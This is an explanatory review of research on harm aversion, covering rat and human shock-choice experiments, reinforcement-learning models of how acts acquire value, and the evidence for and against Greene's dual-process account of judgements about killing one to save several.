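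Some evidence suggests that rats care about the victim's state. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats learned to open a small cage and free a trapped cagemate. They kept doing this even when the layout separated the two afterwards, so they were not just seeking company. But opening the door also ends the trapped rat's signs of distress, so the free rats may have been acting to stop those signs rather than to help.

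Lichtenberg, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, measured dopamine, a chemical that the brain releases when things turn out better than expected. Rats held back from pressing a lever for food when pressing would shock a neighbour. Their dopamine rose on those trials, though less than when they avoided a shock to themselves. In another task, a sound warned two rats that one of them was about to receive a shock, and five seconds later a light showed which. When the light indicated the neighbour, the other rat's dopamine rose. Relief seems the natural explanation, since a rat that felt only its neighbour's pain should not have reacted that way. The results suggest that a rat can put some value on sparing a neighbour, but much more on sparing itself.

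Researchers separate the two motives in people by letting them easily leave the room where another person is suffering. Those who only want to stop feeling bad tend to leave, while those who care about the sufferer help anyway. The rats with two levers had no way to leave. But the motive makes little difference to whether rats have an aversion to harming. An aversion requires only an unpleasant reaction that makes the animal less likely to do harm, and some rats have that whichever explanation is right.

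Christian Keysers, who helped run the 2020 experiment, says in Neuroscience News' *Rats avoid to hurt other rats* that nobody knows the rats' motive, and that we don't always know why people do good deeds either. He also told National Geographic that the impulse is at least 93 million years old, since that is when the ancestors of rats and humans split. That follows only if both species inherited it from a common ancestor. Two social species could also have evolved it separately, and a few experiments on rats, monkeys and pigeons can't show which happened.

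### The price of a shock

Researchers can test people without exposing them to a victim's squeals. In 2014 the psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues introduced a task in which one participant, the decider, repeatedly chooses between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The decider always gets the money, but the shocks would go to the decider in some trials and to an anonymous stranger in others.

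The researchers first find a shock level that each person rates as mildly painful. Nobody receives money or shocks until the end of the task, when a computer picks one trial and carries it out. Neither the stranger nor the experimenters learn what the decider chose, so the decider can't improve their reputation by being kind.

Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, explain how one equation describes the choices. It gives the value to the decider of taking the more painful option instead of the less painful one:

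value difference = (1 − k) × extra money − k × extra shocks

Here k is the decider's harm aversion, a number between 0 and 1. Each decider has one k for shocks to herself and another for shocks to the stranger. If k is 0, she will accept any number of shocks for a penny. As k approaches 1, money has almost no effect on her choice.

She is indifferent when the value difference is zero, which means that (1 − k) × extra money equals k × extra shocks. The price of one shock is therefore k/(1 − k). If k is 1/3, the price is half a unit of money, so ten extra shocks cost 5 units. If someone offers her 6 units for them, the value difference is (2/3 × 6) − (1/3 × 10), or about 0.67, and she should accept. At 4 units it is about −0.67, and she should refuse.

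Real people are less consistent than that, so the researchers convert the value difference into a probability of accepting, 1/(1 + e^(−b × value difference)), where b is larger for more consistent people. With b = 3, the decider in the example would accept 6 units about 88% of the time, 4 units about 12% of the time, and an offer at her point of indifference half the time.

The value of k also depends on the unit of money. A price of 50p per shock gives k = 1/3 if the money is measured in pounds, but 50/51 if it is measured in pence. Comparing k between people or conditions within one experiment therefore makes sense, but a price is easier to understand.

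Crockett and her colleagues found in 2014 that most people wanted more money to shock a stranger than to take the same shock themselves, and would give up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves. The researchers called this "hyperaltruistic", since theories of empathy generally assume that people mind another's pain no more than their own. Yu and colleagues report that an independent group found the same with a different task.

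The name makes people sound kinder than they were. In a later experiment, people who had taken no active drug wanted an average of 35p for each shock to themselves and 44p for each shock to a stranger. At 44p, a decider would give a stranger ten shocks for £5. People in the task wanted more money to hurt a stranger than to be hurt themselves, but many still took the money.

People give up more money to spare a stranger a shock than to spare themselves one, perhaps because they know how bad a shock feels to them but not to someone else, and so leave a margin for error. They take longer over decisions about the stranger, and those who slow down most tend to have the largest gap between the two amounts. They may also expect to feel guilty about hurting someone else.

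Yu and colleagues favour another explanation, that money seems worth less when it comes from hurting somebody. In their brain-imaging study, the dorsal striatum, a deep brain region that responds to rewards, reacted less to money earned by shocking a stranger than to money earned by shocking oneself. The difference was larger in people with a larger gap between their prices for shocking a stranger and for shocking themselves. The anterior cingulate cortex responded when people expected a stranger's pain, but the strength of that response did not predict the price gap. This is compatible with the rat experiment, because silencing the rats' cingulate affected whether they avoided harm at all, while the imaging study was about why some people avoid harming strangers more than themselves.

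People also give up more for some strangers than for others. In *Moral Chivalry* (2016), Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues gave 57 adults £20 each and told them that whatever they had left at the end would be multiplied by up to ten. In each of 20 trials, a participant could give up as much as £1 to prevent a painful shock to another person. Participants paid more to spare a woman than to spare a man.

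### Serotonin and dopamine

In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) tested whether the amount people will give up to avoid hurting another is fixed or can be changed by drugs. They gave 89 healthy volunteers either a placebo or citalopram, an antidepressant that makes more of the chemical messenger serotonin available in the brain. Another 86 received either a placebo or levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers who tested them knew who had taken what.

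People on citalopram gave up 60p per shock to spare themselves and 73p to spare a stranger, compared with 35p and 44p for people on placebo. Over the 172 choices, they chose about 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for the stranger than the placebo group did. The drug did not change how much pain they could stand, and its effect was larger in people who had received a larger dose for their weight. To check whether the drug had merely made people slower to act, Crockett and colleagues had deciders press a key to add shocks in some trials and to remove them in others. The effect did not depend on which action the key press performed.

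Citalopram raised both prices about equally, making people more cautious about pain whether they or someone else would feel it. Serotonin therefore seems to affect how much people mind unpleasant outcomes in general.

Levodopa did not significantly change either price taken separately, but it narrowed the gap between them, and people who took it gave the stranger about ten more shocks than people on placebo. The evidence for this is weaker, because the effect on the gap was only just significant (p = 0.040) and a direct test of whether the two drugs affected the gap differently was not significant (p = 0.15). Crockett and colleagues suggest that dopamine may make people less uncertain about how much a shock hurts someone else, or keener to take a reward when they are safe from the shock themselves.

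### When the choice is about losing money

In the standard task, people can earn more money by choosing more painful shocks for a stranger. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, had 80 people make these choices and also choices in which they could only lose money. In the second kind, choosing the more painful option for the stranger reduced their own loss.

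When the money was framed as a gain, people wanted more of it to shock the stranger than to shock themselves, as in the earlier studies. When it was framed as a loss, that difference disappeared, and people chose the more painful options more often. A pound has the same value in both cases, so a fixed exchange rate between money and a stranger's pain can't explain the change. People seem to mind hurting someone more when they think of it as profiting from him.

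When Zhang and colleagues estimated separately how much weight people gave to money and to shocks, the weight on the stranger's shocks, compared with their own, depended on whether they stood to gain or lose. The relative weight on money did not change significantly, so the results don't clearly support the idea that ill-gotten money loses its value. The explanation from brain imaging may therefore cover only part of what happens.

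In a second experiment, registered in advance, Zhang and colleagues gave people a nasal spray of either salt water or oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Oxytocin did not change the gap when people could gain money, but restored it when they could only lose money. People given oxytocin were also more likely to describe the task as harming others, which seemed to explain part of the effect. Zhang and colleagues point out that the effects of oxytocin on kindness have varied with the person and the situation, so other researchers need to repeat this result before anyone relies on it.

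### Patients who ask for less

Brain disease can reduce how much money people will give up to avoid shocking someone else. Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, gave a version of Crockett's task to 23 patients with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia and 20 with Alzheimer's disease. Frontotemporal dementia damages the front of the brain and often changes a person's character. People who knew the patients reported antisocial behaviour, such as lying or stealing, in 21 of the 23 with frontotemporal dementia and four of the 20 with Alzheimer's.

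The frontotemporal patients were less averse to harming a stranger than the Alzheimer's patients, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and general mental decline. They were also less averse to harming themselves, by almost exactly as much. So they may have lost some of their dislike of bad outcomes in general, whereas people on citalopram seemed to gain some. The study had no healthy comparison group, so it is unclear how far either group of patients was from normal.

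Patients with a weaker aversion to harming others had less empathic concern, more callous traits and a thinner cortex in the lower front part of the right hemisphere. This region overlaps with the one that Blair thinks represents outcomes as good or bad, and damage there also affects people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas. For aversion to harming oneself, most of the corresponding links with personality and empathy were not significant. But Phan and colleagues found no significant difference between the links for self and other when they compared them directly, so the study doesn't show that the antisocial changes come specifically from caring less about others.

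The patients knew that nobody in the study would receive a shock, because the researchers did not want to hurt or deceive them. But people don't always do what they imagine they would. FeldmanHall and colleagues compared real and imagined choices of this sort in *What we say and what we do* (2012), and found that people gave up less money to spare someone when the money and the shocks were real. Contreras-Huerta, Lockwood and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, ran an entirely imaginary version online with 325 people and still found the usual gap between self and stranger. Imaginary choices therefore seem to preserve some comparisons between conditions, even if they make people look kinder than they are. Dementia could add a further difficulty, because a patient may find the shock harder to imagine but care just as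 much about it.

The patients' aversion to harming others was also related to only one kind of bad behaviour. Those with less of it broke more rules, for example by stealing, but were no more aggressive than the rest (p = 0.92). If the aversion mainly kept people from attacking one another, as Blair first proposed, its loss should have shown most in aggression. But Phan and colleagues studied only 43 patients and could have missed a modest link. Patients who lash out in confusion or frustration may also not be weighing anyone's pain against a gain, which is all the task measures. Stealing involves more of that weighing.

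## How the aversion attaches to actions as well as to suffering

In Crockett's task, people give a stranger shocks by choosing one of two offers on a screen. Parents don't scold children for choosing offers on screens, so people presumably hold back because of the thought of the shocks. That makes the task a fairly pure measure of outcome aversion. To measure action aversion, researchers need a violent act that hurts nobody.

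### Pretending to kill

Fiery Cushman, Kurt Gray and two colleagues staged mock attacks for *Simulating Murder*, with 108 volunteers aged 18 to 35. One group carried out five of them. They hit a man's fake shin, a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg, with a hammer. They smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a heavy replica handgun into the man's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. A second group watched somebody else do these things. A third made similar movements without a victim, such as cutting a cardboard loaf or knocking the dust out of a hand broom.

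Before each act, the experimenter described it and stressed that it would hurt nobody. The volunteer then thought about it for a minute, holding the hammer or gun if they were about to attack. The researchers used blood pressure and the heart's output to calculate how strongly the blood vessels resisted the flow of blood. This resistance rises when small vessels tighten, as they tend to under threat.

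In the minute before the act, resistance averaged 75 units above its resting level in people about to attack, 34 in people about to watch and 29 in people about to do something harmless. The gap between attacking and watching was a little over half a standard deviation. Before the first act, when nobody had yet done or seen anything, the averages were 90, 31 and 30. Over all the readings, the attackers' resistance was higher than that of the watchers (p < 0.05) and of the people making harmless movements (p < 0.01).

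The most important comparison is with people who only watched. Someone who mimes a shooting might be upset because she can't help picturing a real one. But someone watching her should picture the same wound, so the researchers concluded that part of the aversion comes from performing the act.

A person holding the gun may still picture the wound more vividly than a bystander, or worry more about what the experimenter thinks of her. The volunteers' own reports don't settle this, because attackers and watchers reported about the same amount of bad feeling. The physiological results also come from a smaller sample than the number of volunteers suggests. Equipment failures and other problems removed 33 people from these results, and each average before the act is based on 34 to 49 readings, with up to three from the same person.

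*Aversive for Me, Wrong for You* (Miller and Cushman, 2013) describes a follow-up, then unpublished, that addresses some of these doubts. Volunteers mimed some attacks in the usual way and others in an odd way, such as pulling a trigger with a piece of string instead of a finger, or dropping a hammer on a foot with a rope and pulley instead of hitting the foot with it. The imagined injury was the same, but blood pressure rose more when people were about to act in the usual way. A vivid picture of the wound can't easily explain that difference, though using a finger may still make the shooting feel more real than using a string.

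If the reaction works as a brake, it should be strongest just before the act. McDonald, Defever and Navarrete (*Killing for the greater good*, 2017) put students into a virtual-reality version of the switch and footbridge cases and analysed data from 222 of them. The students' skin conductance was higher when saving five people meant pushing a man than when it meant flipping a switch. When they had to push, it was higher before the act than after it. More aroused students were less likely to do the harm, but a test of whether arousal explained the difference between the two cases was not significant.

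*Simulating Murder* also tested for a link between bodily reactions and moral judgements. In a separate study, volunteers counted backwards in sevens, a stressful task, and later read about an overloaded lifeboat that would sink unless someone went overboard. Those whose blood vessels tightened more during the arithmetic rated pushing a person overboard as less acceptable (r = −0.31). But only 51 of the 108 volunteers provided usable data, and the link disappeared when volunteers had to answer yes or no. In the study of mock attacks, the corresponding correlation across all the groups was −0.32.

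Another bodily measure fits less well. Park, Kappes and colleagues (2016), in *At the heart of morality lies neuro-visceral integration*, measured how much the time between heartbeats varied in 64 resting students. More variation is a sign that the brain and the body's organs regulate each other well. Students with less variation made more utilitarian judgements. The researchers then estimated separately how strongly each student favoured saving the most people and how strongly each opposed doing harm. Only the preference for saving the most people was related to the heartbeat measure.

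### Disliking the act and disliking the suffering

Staging attacks takes a lot of work, and it mainly measures how people feel about their own acts. *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?* (Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman, 2014) used a questionnaire to test whether the same feelings affect how people judge others. Some questions asked how much it would upset participants to do something that looks violent but harms nobody, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. Others asked how much it would upset them to see somebody suffer, for instance after stepping on broken glass. Participants also judged dilemmas in which harming one person would save several.

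In the first experiment, with 330 people, dislike of the acts and dislike of the suffering predicted condemnation about equally well (r = 0.35 and 0.34). But everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, so earlier answers might have influenced later ones. For the second experiment, the researchers went back to 93 people who had judged the dilemmas two or three years before. Dislike of the acts still predicted condemnation (0.31). Dislike of the suffering was a weaker predictor (0.18) and added nothing once the researchers controlled for dislike of the acts. In the third experiment, separate groups of 73 answered one kind of question each, hidden among many others. The correlation with condemnation was 0.49 for acts and 0.15 for suffering, and the difference was only just significant.

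Somebody suffers whatever happens in a dilemma. A man who can't bear suffering has a reason to spare the stranger and a reason to save the five, so his dislike of suffering doesn't tell us which he will choose. This is a likelier explanation of the finding than that people who condemn the push care little about the victim.

The fifth experiment removed this complication by having only one victim. A dying man, John, wants to die and asks Carl to kill him, and the researchers listed 23 ways of doing it, from pills to a shotgun. One group rated how wrong each method would be, another rated how much John would suffer, and a third rated how much it would upset them to act out the killing in a film. Across the 23 methods, wrongness correlated with both the upset of acting it out (0.66) and John's suffering (0.68). These two ratings were nearly unrelated to each other (0.13), and together they accounted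 for 79% of the variance in wrongness.

Dislike of the act predicted condemnation better than suffering did in two experiments and about as well in two others. Participants in the fourth experiment were asked only about acts, and their dislike of the acts also predicted condemnation in cases where nobody touches the victim. The correlation was 0.31 in those cases and 0.38 where the harm was close and physical. Someone's aversion may therefore attach to a general idea such as "doing harm" as well as to the movement of stabbing.

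A questionnaire records what people expect to feel, which may differ from what they would feel. Some answers may also have reflected worries about consequences. One question was about shooting at a consenting friend behind bulletproof glass, and people might worry that the glass would fail. Another was about hitting a corpse's hand with a hammer, which many people would find disrespectful. For the third experiment, the researchers kept only three harmless acts to which the other person had agreed, and the correlation was higher.

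It is harder to tell whether the aversion causes the moral judgement or the judgement causes the aversion. Someone who thinks stabbing is wicked may dislike miming it for that reason. Miller and colleagues reply that if moral views caused the upset, the more painful methods in the mercy-killing experiment, which seemed more wrong, should also have been more upsetting to act out, and they were not noticeably so. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on averages for only 23 methods. And even a correlation of 0.49 leaves about three quarters of the variation in people's judgements unexplained.

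### How an act gets a value of its own

Cushman (2013) explained action aversion with an idea from computer science, and Crockett (2013) made a very similar proposal in *Models of morality*. Programs that learn from reward can choose actions in two ways, and brains seem to use both.

A driver who finds her road closed and works out another route is using model-based valuation. She follows each possible turn on a mental map and picks the one that leads to the best place. This is flexible but slow, and it becomes unmanageable when there are many turns. A driver who means to go to the beach on Sunday but turns towards the office is doing something more like model-free valuation. The turn feels right because it has worked out well on many mornings, and she doesn't consult the map.

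Experiments with rats can distinguish valuing an action from valuing its outcome. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then take it out and feed it until it is full. When they return it, the rat goes straight back to pressing under some conditions but not others, so rats apparently can value an action itself as well as its outcome.

A model-free learner stores one number, Q, for each act in each kind of situation. After doing the act, it compares Q with the result, r, and moves Q part of the way towards r:

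Q ← Q + a(r − Q)

Here a is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the learner corrects each time. Suppose three-year-old Tom has no feeling yet about hitting, so Q is 0. Each time he hits someone, the crying and the scolding that follow count as −1. If a is 0.2, his first three hits change Q as follows:

- first hit: 0 + 0.2 × (−1 − 0) = −0.20
- second hit: −0.20 + 0.2 × (−1 + 0.20) = −0.36
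- third hit: −0.36 + 0.2 × (−1 + 0.36) ≈ −0.49

Each step is smaller than the one before, because Tom is less surprised each time. After ten hits Q is about −0.89, and it never falls below −1. These numbers only illustrate the rule, and nobody has measured them in a child. Q doesn't record why hitting is bad. It could have reached −0.49 because Tom's sister cried, his mother got angry or he was punched back.

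Suppose an adult on the footbridge has a value of −0.49 for pushing people. Model-based valuation compares five lives saved with one lost and favours pushing. Model-free valuation returns −0.49 whether the push would save five people or five thousand. Her value for flipping a railway switch is missing or close to zero, so in the switch case model-free valuation doesn't offset the count of lives. The mock attacks work the same way. The attacker knows that the knife is rubber, but her Q for drawing a knife across a throat doesn't depend on that knowledge.

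A good outcome changes Q only afterwards, and only partly. If she pushes and the result counts as +1, Q rises from −0.49 to about −0.19, so pushing would still be aversive the next time. After a second success, Q would be slightly positive. An actor who pretends to stab someone and sees that nothing bad happens (r = 0) should lose a fifth of his remaining aversion each time. *Simulating Murder* found no sign that people reacted less to the later acts, but they performed five different acts once each, so this was a weak test.

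The learner has to store the situation along with the action, because people are averse to swinging a hammer at a shin but not at a nail, though the arm movement is much the same. Miller and Cushman report that people also dislike kicking a realistic baby doll, which suggests that the learner recognises situations by how they look rather than by what the person knows about them.

When an act regularly leads to a second act that already has a bad value, the first also takes on some of that value through learning. Tom may therefore come to dislike raising his fist, although it is the blow that makes his sister cry.

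Most people have never shot anyone, though, and the volunteers in *Simulating Murder*, mostly Harvard undergraduates, seemed to find firing the gun among the worst of the five acts. Cushman suggests that people can acquire these values by watching others, including in films, or by being told what happens. In experiments outside morality, people who only watch someone else get a shock after a signal, or are only told that a shock will follow it, begin to sweat at the signal. Crockett adds that a person might work out an act's consequences in her head and use them to train the model-free value, so that it changes as she learns about the world.

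### Reflexes and the order of events

Crockett thinks a third system is also involved, a reflex-like one that makes animals approach likely rewards and hold back from likely harm. She calls it Pavlovian, after Ivan Pavlov's experiments on conditioned reflexes. We can learn to expect something unpleasant, but the response of freezing or holding back is fixed. In her account, each system adds weight for or against an action, and the choice depends on the total. Expecting screams and a terrified face would add weight against pushing.

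The same reflex might interrupt reasoning. Someone thinking through the consequences of an act may break off on reaching something horrible and give little weight to whatever follows. In the switch case, the death on the side track and the rescue of the five are separate results of one act, so a person who breaks off at the death can still count the five lives. If they would have to drop a man through a trapdoor to stop the boxcar, the rescue comes after the death and depends on it, so breaking off at the death means giving little weight to the rescue too. This would explain why people think it worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect.

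Cushman attributes the same difference to learning. Using a man to stop a boxcar involves adopting the goal of harming him, while diverting the boxcar does not. Adopting such goals has usually turned out badly. For this explanation to work, model-free learning would have to attach values to choices of goal as well as to movements, and there is some evidence that it does so outside morality.

Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, objects that this last explanation depends on assumptions Cushman hasn't defended. She points out that people learn to dislike many acts without thinking them wrong, much as Nichols had said about Blair's model. She adds that hardly anyone has tested its central prediction, that people whose acts have had different consequences will make different moral judgements.

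### What has to be inborn

The update rule has no effect until something gives r a value. The learning is not specific to morality, since rats do it with food and people do it with money. Greene and Young (2020) write that the brain systems that value actions and outcomes are central to moral thinking, and that none of the systems involved has so far turned out to be specifically moral. If this account includes an instinct against harming, we should look for it in whatever gives another person's pain an r of −1.

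The violent act itself may be the inborn trigger. In 2004 Joshua Greene and colleagues suggested that violence at close quarters, the only kind available to our primate ancestors, sets off an evolved aversion. A child would then need no practice to dislike hitting. But guns are far too recent for us to have evolved an aversion to them, and the gun seemed to be among the most aversive of the mock attacks. It is also unclear why toddlers would hit so much if they were born with this aversion.

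Blair proposed that the victim's distress triggers the aversion. This raises a puzzle, because people become averse to much more than crying. An adult can be appalled by poisoning, which may be silent, and by slander, which the victim may never hear about. A child has to learn that these things harm people. Genes help build the brain before any of that learning, so they can't specify which nerve cells will later represent "harm", or wire those cells to an unpleasant feeling in advance.

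The aversion to sex with siblings suggests how evolution could get round this. Genes can't list anyone's brothers and sisters, but evidence that Cushman cites suggests that people inherit a way of picking out kin from cues such as having lived with another child when young. This cue can wrongly pick out people who aren't kin. Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel studied unrelated people who had grown up together in the communal children's groups of Israeli kibbutzim. The longer two people had lived together, the stronger their sexual aversion to each other.

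Cries, screams and frightened faces could serve as similar cues for harm. The genes would only have to make these unpleasant, and the conditioning that Blair described could extend the dislike to the acts that cause them and eventually to the general idea of hurting someone. On this view there is no inborn concept of harm, and we should expect mistakes in both directions. People would recoil from attacking a doll or using a stage knife, and they might feel little when signing an order for torture or pressing the button that releases a bomb, as *Simulating Murder* points out.

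Steven Byrnes makes a proposal of this kind in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong. He divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that genes wire in advance. The prewired parts contain rough detectors for signs of another person, such as a face or a voice. The learning parts come to predict when these detectors will respond, so that eventually just thinking about a person sets off the same signal. Imagining what she feels also calls up some of the thinker's own feelings. The prewired parts can then react to distress combined with the signal for another person, without needing any concept of harm. Byrnes thinks the reaction depends on whether the thinker regards her as a friend or an enemy, which would explain why people sometimes enjoy an enemy's pain.

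Byrnes calls this a sketch, a hypothesis about circuits that nobody has yet traced in people. Some cells in the rat's cingulate cortex respond both to the rat's own pain and to another rat's, which gives some support to the idea that imagining another's pain calls up one's own. The proposal would also help with a problem for simple conditioning. A man who cheats strangers by post never sees them cry, so under the update rule any aversion he had should fade with each letter. If the thought of a victim can itself be unpleasant, it can maintain the aversion.

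The rival view is that children need no special sensitivity to distress to learn the aversion, because the punishment and teaching that adults already provide would be enough. In the update rule, a scolding can supply the −1 just as well as a sister's tears. This view still requires an inborn dislike of pain and of anger from people the child depends on, but neither is specific to harming others.

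A model-free value created by punishment would persist when punishment was no longer possible, just as the rat goes on pressing for food it doesn't want. People often object that we hold back even when nobody could find out, as the deciders in Crockett's task did, but this doesn't show that concern for the victim was there from the start. Blair's argument that smacks come too late to teach well is also weaker than it looks, because a value can pass backwards from a later event to the acts that led up to it.

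Studies of psychopathic offenders can't settle the question, because these offenders both respond weakly to others' distress and learn poorly from punishment. Studying people with damage to the amygdala, where Blair thinks the learning happens, is another possible test.

Ayars's objection suggests a more direct test. If the aversion comes entirely from punishment and teaching, children whose parents seldom scold them for hitting should mind hitting less, however often they have seen other children cry. If it comes from seeing others' distress, the crying should matter more than the scolding. Children may also learn explicit rules, which would complicate the comparison. Cushman allows for both inborn and learned aversions to acts, and notes that there is little evidence on whether the two work through the same mechanism.

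## The dual-process account of judgements about killing one to save several

Someone on the footbridge who recoils from pushing the stranger can still see that five deaths are worse than one. Joshua Greene proposed that the recoil and the counting of lives come from different kinds of mental process, which compete to determine the person's judgement. Cushman and Crockett each later developed this proposal with ideas about model-free valuation.

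On Greene's dual-process account, the thought of pushing a man to his death triggers an automatic emotional response, which is fast, effortless and involuntary. This response inclines people to judge that they must not push. Working out that pushing would save more people is a controlled process, which is slower, takes effort and uses working memory, the capacity to hold things in mind while thinking about them. People who approve of pushing have overridden their emotional response by reasoning. The thought of flipping a switch triggers a much weaker emotional response, so most people can easily override it and approve.

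The claim is about what usually causes each judgement. A few people who refuse to push after long thought, or approve without any, would not refute it. Nor does it imply that either judgement is correct, although Greene has since used it to argue against deontology. It does lead to four predictions:

- Brain regions involved in emotion should be more active when people consider the footbridge case than when they consider the switch case, and regions involved in reasoning should be more active when they approve of pushing.
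- People should take longer to approve of pushing than to refuse.
- A distracting task should slow utilitarian judgements or make them rarer, but leave deontological judgements alone.
- Brain damage that blunts emotion should make people readier to push, but should not change their answers about the switch.

### Brain scans

Greene and four colleagues tested the first prediction in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001). In each of two experiments, nine students judged 60 dilemmas in a brain scanner, some moral and some about other choices, such as which coupon to use in a shop. The researchers called a moral dilemma personal if the act could be expected to do serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and did more than redirect an existing threat. Personal dilemmas included pushing the stranger and taking one person's organs to save five, while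 impersonal ones included flipping the switch and keeping the money from a lost wallet.

The middle part of the frontal lobes, the posterior cingulate cortex and the angular gyrus were more active during the personal dilemmas than during the others. Earlier researchers had linked all three regions with emotion. Some regions involved in working memory were less active, though the second experiment did not replicate this for one of them.

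This comparison is between kinds of story, not between different answers to the same story. Taking someone's organs differs from keeping a wallet in many ways besides how upsetting it is. Greene and colleagues' *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004) concentrated on difficult personal dilemmas. In one of these, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group of people in hiding unless someone smothers a crying baby. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the outer side of the frontal lobes that people use in abstract reasoning, was more active when participants approved of such an act. The anterior cingulate cortex, which may detect conflict between responses, was more active in difficult dilemmas than in easy ones.

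Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critical review of the theory, point out that the 2004 results were more complicated than this. Part of the posterior cingulate, supposedly an emotional region, was also more active when people approved of the sacrifice. Greene and colleagues accepted that utilitarian judgements could not be based on reasoning alone. They also reported no extra activity in emotional regions when people refused.

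Researchers also can't easily infer a mental process from an active brain region, because most regions are involved in several processes. The philosopher Colin Klein raised this broader objection to Greene's evidence in 2011. The regions that Greene had linked with emotion belong to the default mode network, which is active when the mind wanders. In a 2018 study, activity in this network correlated with how detailed people's thoughts were but not with how emotional the thoughts were. A student who thinks about the footbridge may therefore be picturing it in detail, with or without much feeling.

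### Response times

Greene and colleagues compared approving of the push with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. Saying "green" takes longer when the word is "red", because people read the word automatically and this interferes with naming the colour. In the second 2001 experiment, students took longer to approve of personal acts than to reject them, but there was no significant difference in the other dilemmas. The researchers thought this strongly suggested that emotion influences moral judgements and does not merely accompany them.

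In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and three colleagues reanalysed the response times dilemma by dilemma and found that the difference came from a few easy dilemmas, in which fewer than 5% of participants had approved of the act. For example, suppose that ten dilemmas are so easy that everyone says no after four seconds. Another ten are hard, and people split evenly and take seven seconds whichever answer they give. A typical person then refuses 15 times, at an average of five seconds, and approves five times, at an average of seven. Approving looks two seconds slower than refusing, even though the two answers take equally long in the hard dilemmas, the only ones in which anyone approves.

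When McGuire and colleagues removed the easy cases, people were slower on personal dilemmas than on impersonal ones, whichever answer they gave. In his reply, *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, Greene (2009) conceded that they had "convincingly overturned" his interpretation of the response times. He still defended the theory, arguing that newer experiments and evidence from patients also supported it and that it did not depend on dividing dilemmas into personal and impersonal.

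In 2017, Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay pooled studies of response times and found no convincing sign of the predicted fast deontological response that slower reasoning sometimes overrides. They think both the deontological and the utilitarian answer occur to people from the start, and that people then weigh them.

Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested the order of events more directly in 2019. For each dilemma, participants gave the first answer that came to mind, as fast as they could, and then thought it over and answered again. In about 11% of cases they moved from a deontological answer to a utilitarian one, as Greene's theory predicts. In about 74% they gave the utilitarian answer both times. So when the final answer was utilitarian, the first answer had been utilitarian too in nearly nine cases out of ten.

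A defender of the theory could say that people start reasoning while they read the story, before anyone asks for an answer. That is plausible, since the stories take some time to read. Comparing five with one may also take hardly any reasoning, but then, contrary to the theory, utilitarian judgements don't generally depend on slow, effortful thought.

### Distraction and reflection

In 2008, Greene and other colleagues tested the prediction about distraction by having people read dilemmas while digits scrolled across the screen below. In some trials, participants also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. This task slowed their utilitarian judgements but had no effect on the speed of their deontological ones. It did not change how often they gave each answer, so the prediction was only half right.

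Other researchers got mixed results. In 2014 Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon asked people to remember a pattern of dots while they judged a dilemma. When killing one person would save five, people with a harder pattern to remember approved less often. When it would save 500, the difficulty of the pattern made no difference. This seems to support Greene, since the case for killing one to save 500 should be easier to reason about. But Bertram Gawronski and Jennifer Beer pointed out that the number of lives affected people's answers only when the pattern was hard. If utilitarian judgement means considering how many people will live, the people with the harder pattern were more utilitarian.

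The largest of these studies, by Gustav Tinghög and colleagues in 2016, had more than 1,400 participants. Neither distraction nor time pressure affected how often they approved of the sacrifice. Any substantial effect would probably have shown up in a sample of that size.

If reasoning produces utilitarian judgements, encouraging people to reason should produce more of them. In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene tested this by giving some participants the Cognitive Reflection Test before the dilemmas. The test consists of short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and solving them was meant to make people more reflective. These participants gave more utilitarian answers. However, the entry *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* in FORRT's atlas of replications lists two failed attempts to repeat the experiment, published in 2018 and 2023. Reflection may still matter to moral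 judgement, but this experiment is now weak evidence that it does.

### Damage to the frontal lobes

Patients with brain damage provide better evidence, because a scan shows only that a region is active during a judgement, while damage can show that the judgement depends on it. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six people with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that Blair thinks represents outcomes as good or bad. All six were adults when the damage occurred, from burst blood vessels or surgery to remove tumours. They felt little empathy, guilt or embarrassment, but they could reason and they knew the usual moral rules. The researchers compared them with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 who had none.

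All 30 people judged 50 scenarios. The six patients answered much like the others when the scenario was not moral or when the harm was impersonal. Eight of the 21 scenarios involving personal harm were easy, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, and every patient rejected the harm. In each of the other 13, the share who approved was larger among the patients than in either comparison group.

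Over those 13 scenarios, the patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group (p = 0.05) and 5.4 times those of the people with other damage (p = 0.02). If a healthy person would approve of smothering the baby half the time, a patient with 4.7 times the odds would approve about 82% of the time.

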